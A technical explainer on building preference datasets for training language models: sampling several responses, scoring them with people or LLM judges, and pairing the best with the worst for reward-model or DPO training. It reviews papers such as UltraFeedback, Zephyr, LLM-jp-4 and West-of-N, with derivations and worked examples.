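# Building preference datasets by sampling several responses, scoring them and pairing the best with the worst

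## The three steps: sampling, scoring and pairing

Many language models go through preference training late in their development. By then, a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate given responses. Preference training adds comparisons between responses. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. Researchers call the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected". They call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

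People could write both responses in a pair, but having a model produce them is cheaper. The usual procedure has three steps. For each prompt, developers sample several responses from one or more language models. A scorer, which may be a person or another model, then rates them, and a fixed rule selects which responses to pair. The most common rule, best-vs-worst, keeps the highest-scored response as chosen and the lowest-scored as rejected. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the conventional practice. Researchers disagree about whether it is the best rule. It discards every response between the extremes, and it depends heavily on the scorer being right about the two that remain.

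### What the pairs are for

Developers can use preference pairs to train a reward model, which scores the quality of a response to a prompt. They can then use the scores to train the policy with reinforcement learning or to rate new responses. Alternatively, they can train the policy directly on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

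Both uses normally rest on the same assumption about where preferences come from, the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and it turns the rewards of two responses into the probability that a judge will prefer one of them:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

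The sign $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the right-hand form, which depends only on the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1 gives about 0.73, whether the rewards are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

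To train a reward model, developers choose its parameters $\phi$ so that the preferences in the data become as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ the chosen response (the "winner"), $y_l$ the rejected response (the "loser"), and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the pairs. Again only the difference counts. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the loss where it was, so the data cannot fix the zero point of the scale. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set it by convention: they shifted their reward model until demonstrations written by people averaged zero.

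DPO removes the separate reward model. Its starting point is the standard aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. The policy that does this best has a known form:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy produces response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant; the larger it is, the more tightly training holds the policy to the reference model. $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible response, which makes it too expensive to compute. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

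$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

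Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its current parameters $\theta$, and $h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ measures how much more probable a response has become since training began. At the start the policy and the reference model are identical, so $h_\theta$ is zero for both responses and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is largest for pairs the policy still orders wrongly and shrinks as the gap between the two responses' $h_\theta$ values grows.

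For a fixed $\beta$, the loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 5, and that of the rejected response has fallen by 15. The difference is 20, which $\beta$ scales to 2, and the loss is about 0.13. If the chosen response's log-probability had instead fallen by 5 and the rejected response's by 25, the difference would still be 20 and the loss would be the same.

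The scorer's ratings determine which responses enter the data and which of the two counts as chosen, but they appear in neither loss. A pair rated 9 and 2 therefore has the same standing in $D$ as a pair rated 7 and 6, and in standard DPO the size of a score gap can influence the policy only through the selection of pairs. Most variants of the loss keep this property. For example, *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token of each response as its reward, and subtracts a target margin $\gamma$ from the difference between the two rewards. The margin applies to the policy's own log-probabilities and is the same for every pair, regardless of the scorer's ratings.

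### Sampling

Developers must first decide which model's responses to collect. On-policy responses come from the model being trained, and they fit the derivation of DPO well. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both responses from the reference model. When an existing dataset comes from a model that is unavailable, they advise first training the reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

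Other datasets deliberately mix responses from different models. To build UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI ratings, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew four models at random for each prompt from a pool of 17, which included GPT-4, Bard, several sizes of Llama 2 and the much weaker Alpaca 7B. They also put a randomly drawn principle, such as one about honesty, before each prompt to vary the models' behaviour further. They wanted the four responses to differ and to break the link between style and quality. If every good response came from one family of models, a reward model could learn to recognise that family's style and score it highly. Including large and small models from the same family makes the same style appear at several levels of quality.

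When all the responses come from a single model, they differ because the model samples its text randomly. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature controls how random each draw is. At a temperature of 1, the model's own probabilities apply unchanged. Closer to 0, the most likely token is chosen nearly every time, so repeated samples are almost identical. Many recipes also set top-p, which limits each draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Published recipes for preference pairs tend to use temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0. The number of responses per prompt, N, is usually four or five. A larger N widens the gap between the best and worst responses but takes more work to generate and score.

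### Scoring

Scores come in several formats, and the format limits how responses can be paired. One format is an absolute rating, which gives each response a number. Reward models return a number with many decimal places, while an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to rate responses, typically picks a whole number on a short scale. Short scales produce ties. They also produce noise, because a judge that samples its output can rate the same response differently on a second run. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by averaging three ratings from the judge for each response.

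People can rank the responses to one prompt quickly, but a ranking doesn't show how much better one response is than another. The top two may be nearly equal or far apart. Rules that need a score gap therefore cannot work from a ranking alone.

In a pairwise comparison, the scorer takes two responses at once and picks the better one. Five responses make ten pairs, and counting each response's wins gives a ranking. Small specialised models can make these comparisons. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes PairRanker, which has only 0.4 billion parameters and whose choices correlated best with ChatGPT's rankings.

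UltraFeedback offers some evidence that details of the scoring format matter. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 give each response separate scores from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The prompt defined every score, asked for a rationale, and presented all four responses together so that GPT-4 would judge them by the same standard. In a separate run, GPT-4 saw each response on its own and gave it a single overall score. The researchers then trained one reward model on each kind of score and tested both against human preferences. On three datasets, the two models' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other. On the fourth, WebGPT, the model trained on aspect scores agreed with the human preference 65.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the model trained on overall scores. The runs differed in both the number of aspects and whether GPT-4 rated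 the responses side by side, so it is unclear which difference helped.

### Pairing

In a hypothetical example of the pairing rules, a model writes five responses to the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" and a judge rates each from 1 to 10.

| Response | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Starch in the crumb crystallises again as the loaf ages and makes it firm; a refrigerator speeds this up, and reheating partly undoes it | 9 |
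| B | The same account of starch, without the advice on storage | 8 |
| C | The loaf dries out because its water escapes into the air | 6 |
| D | "The starch changes", with no further explanation | 6 |
| E | Mould makes the bread hard | 2 |

Four pairing rules are common. Best-vs-worst pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Best-vs-random keeps the top response as chosen and draws the rejected one at random from the rest. The all-pairs rule uses every pair whose scores differ. A gap rule keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at least a set minimum, here 3 points. The rules produce the following pairs from the five responses, with the chosen response named first.

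| Rule | Pairs | Number of pairs | Score gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-vs-worst | A–E | 1 | 7 |
| Best-vs-random | one of A–B, A–C, A–D, A–E | 1 | 1, 3, 3 or 7 |
| All pairs | A–B, A–C, A–D, A–E, B–C, B–D, B–E, C–E, D–E | 9 | 1, 3, 3, 7, 2, 2, 6, 4, 4 |
| Gap of at least 3 | A–C, A–D, A–E, B–E, C–E, D–E | 6 | 3, 3, 7, 6, 4, 4 |

Best-vs-worst trains the policy on a right explanation against a wrong one and discards responses B, C and D. With such a wide gap, a scorer is less likely to have the order wrong. Best-vs-random produces the same pair a quarter of the time, and another quarter of the time it pairs A with B, which differ only in the advice about storage. Its average gap is 3.5 points, half that of best-vs-worst.

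The all-pairs rule uses every response, some as both chosen and rejected. C is rejected in its pairs with A and B and chosen in its pair with E, so training pushes its probability down in two pairs and up in one. The gap rule removes pairs with close scores, including every pair in which B was rejected. Under this rule, a prompt whose responses vary widely in score contributes many pairs, and one whose responses all score 7 or 8 contributes none. Best-vs-worst gives each prompt at most one pair unless the developers allow more for ties.

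Developers combine these rules with filters. The most basic filter removes prompts whose responses all have the same score, since none is better or worse than the others. When pairing the best response with the worst, developers can also require a minimum gap between the two scores. They also filter out near-duplicates, because a difference in score between two almost identical texts is mostly noise from the scorer.

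Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, use all of these filters. Their task is to rewrite people's gloomy explanations for bad events into more constructive ones. They sample candidate rewrites at a temperature of 0.9. An LLM judge rates each candidate from 1 to 5 on four aspects, and the average is its score. They pair the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest, break ties at random, and require a gap of at least 0.5, or two points in total across the four aspects. They also drop near-duplicates, defined as texts with a ROUGE-L value above 0.95. ROUGE-L measures shared word sequences and reaches 1 for identical texts.

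### From ranked lists to the two extremes

The all-pairs rule came first among these recipes. For InstructGPT, in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses per prompt, because ranking a list is faster than judging pairs one by one. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four responses gave 6 pairs and nine gave 36. The team trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts. At first they shuffled all pairs into one large dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each response appears in $K-1$ pairs, so one pass over the data amounted to several passes over each response. The team then processed all pairs from one prompt together as a single training example and divided their summed loss by the number of pairs. This gave each prompt equal weight however many responses it had, and it took less computation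 because the reward model had to process each response only once.

In 2023, UltraFeedback replaced the contractors with GPT-4. The dataset has 63,967 prompts and 255,864 responses, from which Cui and colleagues count 340,025 pairs. Four responses per prompt would allow 383,802 pairs, and ties presumably account for most of the difference.

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) soon used the dataset to train a policy directly. The policy was a small chat model built on Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They averaged GPT-4's ratings for each response, used the response with the highest average as the chosen one, and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They considered rejecting the lowest-scored response but preferred a random one "to encourage diversity and make the DPO objective more challenging". Read literally, the rule can reject a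 response that tied for the best score, although elsewhere in the paper they describe the rejected response as a lower-scoring one. None of the responses came from Zephyr. After DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1, the model scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that GPT-4 grades, against 6.86 for Meta's ten times larger Llama 2 Chat 70B. The result was striking at the time, but it reflects the whole recipe, so it is weak evidence about the random draw.

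Best-vs-worst pairing spread in 2024 along with on-policy sampling. Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that scored its own responses. The model generated four responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and scored each from 0 to 5, with one point for each of five criteria ranging from basic relevance to expert quality. The researchers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, as Xu and colleagues had done earlier, and discarded prompts where the two scores were equal. The first round produced 3,964 pairs, and the second, which used the improved model, produced 6,942. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions, rose from 9.9% before the first round to 20.4% after the second.

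Later papers most directly copied the version by Meng and colleagues, who kept the prompts from UltraFeedback but discarded its responses. An instruction-tuned model, such as Llama 3 8B Instruct, generated five new responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.8. PairRM, the released form of PairRanker, scored the five, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the pair. They said they regenerated the responses to bring the data closer to what the policy itself would produce. They did this once, without the repeated rounds used for the self-rewarding models. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for response length, Llama 3 8B Instruct won 26.0% of comparisons before this training, 40.3% after DPO and 44.7% after SimPO. As with Zephyr, the experiment compared training methods on the same pairs and did not vary the pairing rule. Xiao and colleagues cite this work when they report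 that five samples per prompt are enough in practice for large gains.

### A current recipe: LLM-jp-4

The technical report *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) documents a current version of the procedure in unusual detail. It describes two open Japanese models, one with about 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion that uses about 4 billion for each token. Both models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. After pre-training, each goes through SFT and then DPO, with no reinforcement learning.

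The developers drew most prompts at random from the SFT data and added one source with safety-related instructions. Each of the two models generated four responses per prompt at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, so each has its own on-policy dataset. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The project allows only models under open-source licences to help make training data, which excluded the proprietary GPT models and Claude, as well as Meta's Llama.

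For most prompts, the judge wrote a brief justification and then rated helpfulness from 1 to 10. Its instructions list usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity as criteria. They also tell it to base the rating mainly on the final answer, not to mark down reasoning just for being short, and to deduct points for repetition and filler. Safety prompts have a separate scale from 1 to 5, on which 4 and 5 mean the response is safe, 3 means it is safe but unhelpful or otherwise badly flawed, and 1 and 2 mean a violation. A single unsafe passage should bring an otherwise good response down to 1 or 2.

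The pairing rule is best-vs-worst with thresholds on both the top score and the gap.

| | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 |
| Highest score must be | above 6 | above 3 |
| Gap between highest and lowest must be | at least 2 | at least 1 |

The condition on the top score excludes prompts for which the model gives no good response. If four responses are rated 6, 4, 2 and 1, the gap is wide, but Liu and colleagues leave the prompt out because the best response is mediocre. The thresholds are otherwise fairly lenient. A pair rated 10 and 8 qualifies, so a rejected response can be good. On the safety scale, a pair rated 5 and 4 qualifies although neither response breaks a safety rule.

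If several responses tie for the highest score, the procedure draws one of them as the chosen response. If several tie for the lowest, it draws up to two as rejected responses, using a fixed random seed so that others can reproduce the draw. Scores of 8, 8, 5 and 5 therefore give two pairs with the same chosen response.

The last filter discards any pair in which one response has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. The developers use it because judges often favour longer answers, and a policy trained on their scores may learn to write at length. The filter can remove pairs with very clear scores. In the bread example, if A had 150 tokens and E had 60, the developers would discard the pair for its ratio of 2.5, despite its gap of 7 points.

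This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. Safety pairs make up less than 1% of each set. DPO training then made two passes over the data, with the SFT model as the reference and $\beta = 0.5$, five times the value used in Zephyr.

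## The case for pairing the best response with the worst

The main argument for pairing the best response with the worst is that most of the labels should be right even when many individual ratings are inaccurate. A scorer is most likely to reverse the order of two responses when they are nearly equal in quality, and it seldom confuses an excellent response with a terrible one. The method requires a few extra samples per prompt, but these usually cost much less than a better scorer or more human labels.

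### Errors on close calls

Several kinds of scorer err more on close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers and judged some of the pairs again in a second session. They picked the same side in 73.9% of the repeated comparisons where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". Only 75 comparisons were repeated, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The researchers still used only the "much better" judgements to test their models. LLM judges show a similar pattern. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that their inconsistency and their disagreements with people both depend on how close the two responses are.

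Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, took 512 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which people chose between two replies in a dialogue, and had GPT-4 compare each pair 12 times. They sorted the pairs by the gap between a reward model's scores for the two replies. In the fifth with the widest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for over half the pairs, and it agreed with the human label 83% of the time. In the fifth with the narrowest gaps, it gave the same verdict every time for fewer than 40% of pairs, and agreement with the human labels fell below 50%. The reward model had been trained on these labels, so its gaps may partly reflect what it had memorised. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports the same trend with gaps averaged over ten reward models.

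### How much the extremes help

A simple model shows how large the benefit could be. Suppose the true quality $q$ of a response is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer's rating is $s = q + e$, where the error $e$ varies from response to response, is independent of quality, and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so half the variance in the ratings is noise.

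Because of the noise, a rating overstates how unusual a response is. Given a rating $s$, the true quality is normal with mean $s/2$ and variance $1/2$. For two responses with a score gap $g$, the difference in true quality therefore has mean $g/2$ and variance $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$. The label is right when that difference is positive, so

$$P(\text{label is right} \mid g) = \Phi(g/2)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

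| Score gap | Chance that the label is right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 4 | 98% |

For a random pair, each rating has variance 2, so their difference has variance 4 and standard deviation 2, and $g/2$ is the absolute value of a standard normal variable $Z$. Since $\Phi(Z)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $\Phi(|Z|)$ is uniform between 0.5 and 1, with mean 0.75. The same answer follows from the correlation between the difference in quality and the difference in ratings, which is $1/\sqrt{2}$. Two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation $\rho$ have the same sign with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which here is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 = 0.75$.

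With five responses, the highest of five standard normal draws exceeds the lowest by 2.33 on average. The ratings have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the average score gap is 3.29. If every prompt had exactly that gap, the labels would be right $\Phi(1.645) = 95\%$ of the time. But gaps vary, and because $\Phi$ flattens as it rises, a narrow gap costs more accuracy than an equally unusual wide gap adds. The variance of $g/2$ is about 0.37, and the usual second-order correction is

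$$\tfrac12\,\Phi''(1.645) \times 0.37 \approx -0.03$$

This brings the figure down to about 92%, and numerical integration over the distribution of gaps confirms it.

By the same method, best-vs-random gets about 80% of its labels right with five responses. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) gives a fuller theory of both rules. Developers could also improve a random pair by rating each response repeatedly and averaging the ratings, but they would need about 15 independent ratings of each response, or 30 in all, to reach 92%. Best-vs-worst reaches 92% with five ratings, though it needs three more responses.

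In the model, the highest and lowest scores are also partly due to luck. The average gap between them is 3.29, but the average difference in true quality is only half that. The 92% depends on the errors being independent. A scorer that overrates every long response, for example, would do worse.

Besides sampling more responses, another way to widen the gap in quality is to compare responses to different prompts, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) suggests. These differ more in quality, on average, than two responses to the same prompt. The paper also assumes that a label is more likely to be right when the difference in quality is larger, so the labels should be more accurate.

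### West-of-N

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) introduces a self-training method for reward models based on this argument. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". In self-training, a teacher model labels new data and a student model learns from the labels.

The developers first train the teacher on existing preference pairs. For each new prompt, they sample N responses from the policy and select the pair whose order the teacher predicts with the most confidence, which in practice means the best and the worst response. They can then discard pairs with low confidence, or pairs whose responses the policy would rarely produce. Finally, they train the student on both the original and the new pairs.

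In most of the experiments, the teacher takes two responses at once and predicts which is better. Comparing every pair among 64 responses would take 2,016 matches, so Pace and colleagues ran a knockout tournament that takes 94. The first round has 32 random matches. A 31-match bracket among the winners then picks the best response, and another among the losers picks the worst. The student scores one response at a time, because reinforcement learning needs a single number for each response.

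#### The theorem

Pace and colleagues prove that the labels become reliable as N grows, provided the teacher is good enough. Let $P_\theta(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x)$ be the teacher's probability that $y_+$ is better than $y_-$, and let $P^*$ be the true probability. Suppose the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every prompt and every pair of responses. Then

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} P^*(y_{\text{best}} \succ y_{\text{worst}} \mid x) \;\ge\; 1 - 2\varepsilon$$

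To prove it, take any two responses $y_+$ and $y_-$ that the policy can produce. A large enough sample will contain both. The method selects the pair with the highest teacher probability, so the teacher must be at least as confident about the selected pair as about this one. At worst, the teacher's probability is $\varepsilon$ too high for the selected pair and $\varepsilon$ too low for the other:

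$$P^*(y_{\text{best}} \succ y_{\text{worst}}) \ge P_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \succ y_{\text{worst}}) - \varepsilon \ge P_\theta(y_+ \succ y_-) - \varepsilon \ge P^*(y_+ \succ y_-) - 2\varepsilon$$

This holds for every choice of $y_+$ and $y_-$, including the pair whose true order is clearest. If the order of some pair is certain, its $P^*$ is 1 and the theorem follows. At least 90% of labels are guaranteed to be right when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, but only at least 50% when it is 0.25, which is no better than chance.

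Both assumptions are hard to satisfy. The error bound has to hold for every pair, and the method selects the pairs the teacher rates most confidently, including those about which it is overconfident. Suppose the teacher gives 0.99 to a pair whose true probability is 0.4. Then $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.59, and the guarantee falls below zero. Average accuracy on a test set cannot rule out such pairs. The teachers in these experiments agreed with held-out human labels only 72.5% of the time on summaries, 66.9% on helpfulness and 71.4% on harmlessness. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human labels, so $\varepsilon$ can't be determined from these figures either.

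The other assumption, that the order of some pair is certain, fails when the policy's responses to a prompt are always about equally good. If the clearest pair has a true probability of 0.7, the guarantee is only $0.7 - 2\varepsilon$, however many responses the developers sample.

By the first inequality in the proof, the true probability for the selected pair is at least the teacher's probability minus $\varepsilon$. This holds for any N, even if the teacher is uncertain about the pair. Developers can check the teacher's probability, which gives them a reason to discard low-confidence pairs.

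#### The experiments

Pace and colleagues tested the method on three datasets: Reddit posts with summaries (TL;DR), Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and UltraFeedback. They used T5 models with 11 billion parameters for the first two and Gemma models with 2 billion for the third. For the datasets with human labels, they trained the teacher on half of the labels. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt in the other half, at a temperature of 0.7, and trained the student on equal numbers of original and new pairs. This let them compare the new pairs directly with human labels for the same prompts.

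The first version of *West-of-N* (2024) lists the percentage of held-out human preferences that each reward model predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Half the human labels | All the human labels | Half the human labels plus West-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 70.9 | 71.6 | 72.5 |
| Helpful | 65.5 | 66.1 | 66.7 |
| Harmless | 70.2 | 72.3 | 72.3 |

Pace and colleagues put the gain at up to about 2.3%. They compare this with about 1% for doubling the human data, a figure from earlier work on summarisation by Stiennon and colleagues. In the table, West-of-N did slightly better than the extra human labels on two datasets and equally well on the third, which is impressive for labels that required no human time. However, the students were about as accurate as their teachers, which judge pairs directly and tend to be more accurate than models that score one response at a time. Some of the gain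 may therefore come from learning from a more accurate teacher, and not from the choice of pairs.

A further experiment on TL;DR varied the pairs and is the most direct evidence for best-vs-worst. The last column shows how useful each reward model was in practice. Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses from the SFT model, and a separately trained judge compared that pick with a single SFT response.

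| Pairs added to half the human labels | Accuracy (%) | Win rate of the pick (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| Two responses per prompt (N = 2) | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| Best-vs-random | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Best-vs-worst | 72.5 | 90.4 |

With N = 2 there is no selection, so the teacher also has to label pairs of similar quality, and the new pairs were slightly harmful. Best-vs-worst pairs improved both the win rate and accuracy on human preferences. The best-vs-random results are harder to explain by label accuracy alone. This method should produce better labels than N = 2, and the win rate did rise, but accuracy on human preferences was the lowest of the four.

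West-of-N helped most when the teacher was already fairly good, as the theorem would suggest. When Pace and colleagues trained the teacher on human labels, the method raised accuracy on TL;DR by 1.6 points, from 70.9%. With labels from PaLM 2, an older Google model, the gain was 1.3 points, from 68.6%. When they made the original pairs by prompting for a deliberately good and a deliberately bad summary, the gain was 0.8 points, from 60.3%.

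Discarding the pairs the teacher was least confident about improved accuracy and the quality of the responses the student picked. Stiennon and colleagues had found that a similar filter on human labels did harm. Pace and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Filtering shrinks a human dataset, while developers can always generate more synthetic pairs. A human label on a close call may also contain information that a model's label lacks.

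A second filter discarded the pairs that the policy was least likely to generate. As N grows, the best and worst responses become less typical of the policy's output, although even at N = 64 they were far more typical than the responses in the human data. The second filter raised accuracy less than the first did but led to better picks.

Pace and colleagues also repeated the procedure on TL;DR, using the first student as the new teacher and responses from a policy that had since gone through reinforcement learning. Accuracy on human preferences fell from 72.5% to 71.5%, but the win rate of the student's picks, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 75.0% to 80.8%. The researchers explain that the human preferences are between responses from other models, so they are a poor test of how well a reward model judges the current policy's responses.

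A very large N could cause reward hacking, because the search might turn up responses that exploit a flaw in the teacher. Pace and colleagues found no sign of this up to 64 responses, and label quality, as measured by GPT-4, kept rising with N. But GPT-4 would miss any flaw it shared with the teacher. These experiments also concern reward models. Xiao and colleagues later trained policies with DPO and found that results could decline at larger N.

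### Keeping only pairs with wide gaps

If wide score gaps make labels more reliable, developers can also use them to filter pairs they already have. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on the Helpful and Harmless data, used it to calculate each pair's score gap (which they call the "preference difference"), and kept the pairs with the widest gaps.

Lin and colleagues base their theoretical argument on the fact that each pair in such a dataset usually has a single label. If 70% of people would prefer the first response, the ideal loss would give that order a weight of 0.7 and the opposite order 0.3, but a single label gives one order all the weight. They calculate the mean squared difference between the ideal loss and the single-label loss and conclude that it is smallest when the gaps between paired responses are wide and similar in size.

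The derivation wrongly treats the probability $p$ that people prefer the chosen response as independent of the reward gap $\Delta$, although in the Bradley-Terry model $p = \sigma(\Delta)$. Without that assumption, the squared difference for one pair is $(1-p)^2\Delta^2$. This is zero when the gap is zero, peaks at a gap of about 1.28 and then declines, so by this measure the closest pairs do no harm.

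The conclusion does hold for the gradient, which drives training. The derivatives of the two losses with respect to $\Delta$ differ by $1-p$. This difference is 0.5 for a pair with no gap, 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.12 at a gap of 2, so using a single label distorts the gradient less as the gap widens.

Lin and colleagues trained reward models on between 40% and 100% of the pairs and used them for reinforcement learning. They also tested the filter with DPO. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' responses with the chosen responses in the test data. The table shows the best win rate, in percent, for each way of selecting a subset.

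| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Widest gaps | Share of pairs kept for widest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B with DPO | 66.8 | 62.2 | 73.6 | 60% |

Filtering beat using the full data each time, by 5 to 11 points. These results are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of several subsets. For Mistral, even a random subset beat the full data by 4.5 points, which gives some idea of the noise. When Lin and colleagues instead trained reward models on the pairs with the narrowest gaps, accuracy dropped below 50%.

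It is less clear why the filter helped. The reward models trained on wide gaps ordered the test pairs about as accurately as the others, but the two scores in each pair were further apart. In reinforcement learning, larger differences in reward have more weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from stronger optimisation, although this would not explain the DPO result.

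More filtering was not always better. Lin and colleagues place the best trade-off at 50% to 60% of the data and suggest that a stricter filter makes the reward model learn an oversimplified version of what people prefer. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* similarly warns that pairs with very wide gaps may contain simple patterns that do not generalise well. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) accepts that close pairs are more often mislabelled, but argues that developers should change how they train on these pairs instead of discarding them.

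### Learning to imitate best-of-N sampling

Another argument for using both extremes would apply even if the scorer never made a mistake. Best-of-N sampling can improve a model's responses without training. The model generates N responses, and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) proposes training a model to produce such responses in a single attempt.

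Gui and colleagues chose best-of-N as the target because it gives a high win rate for a small change in the model. A single response from the original model beats the best of N others only if it is the highest of all $N+1$, so best-of-N wins with probability $N/(N+1)$. The change in the distribution of responses is usually measured by the KL divergence, which for best-of-N is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. With eight responses, the win rate is 89% and the divergence is 1.2. Gui and colleagues prove that no policy with the same divergence can have a win rate more than one percentage point higher. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that both formulas are upper bounds rather than exact values. Gui and colleagues expect the true values to be very close to these bounds, because a language model can produce so many different responses.

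Gui and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on the best responses, the obvious way to imitate best-of-N, barely improved the model with the data they had, although in theory it should work. It also leaves the other responses unused. Their alternative trains on both the best and worst responses, because they can calculate how far apart the two should end up.

Let $u$ be the share of the original model's responses that score lower than a given response. Best-of-N sampling multiplies the probability of that response by $N u^{N-1}$. The logarithm of this factor is the target for $h$, the change in log-probability that also appears in the DPO loss:

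$$h(x,y) = \log N + (N-1)\log u$$

Among N random responses, $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ for the best and $-(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N)$ for the worst. Subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(x,y_{\text{best}}) - h(x,y_{\text{worst}})\big] = (N-1)\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac1k$$

The result is 1 for two responses and about 18.1 for eight. The loss penalises the squared distance between this number and the actual difference for each pair. Developers do not have to tune $\beta$ as they would in DPO, because N determines the target. However, the target is an average, and the loss pulls every pair's difference towards it, even when the best and worst responses are almost equally good.

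As with DPO, training can reduce this loss while making both responses less likely. In practice, the probability then moved to very long responses. Gui and colleagues therefore add the fine-tuning loss on the best response, which keeps its probability high. They call the combination BoNBoN.

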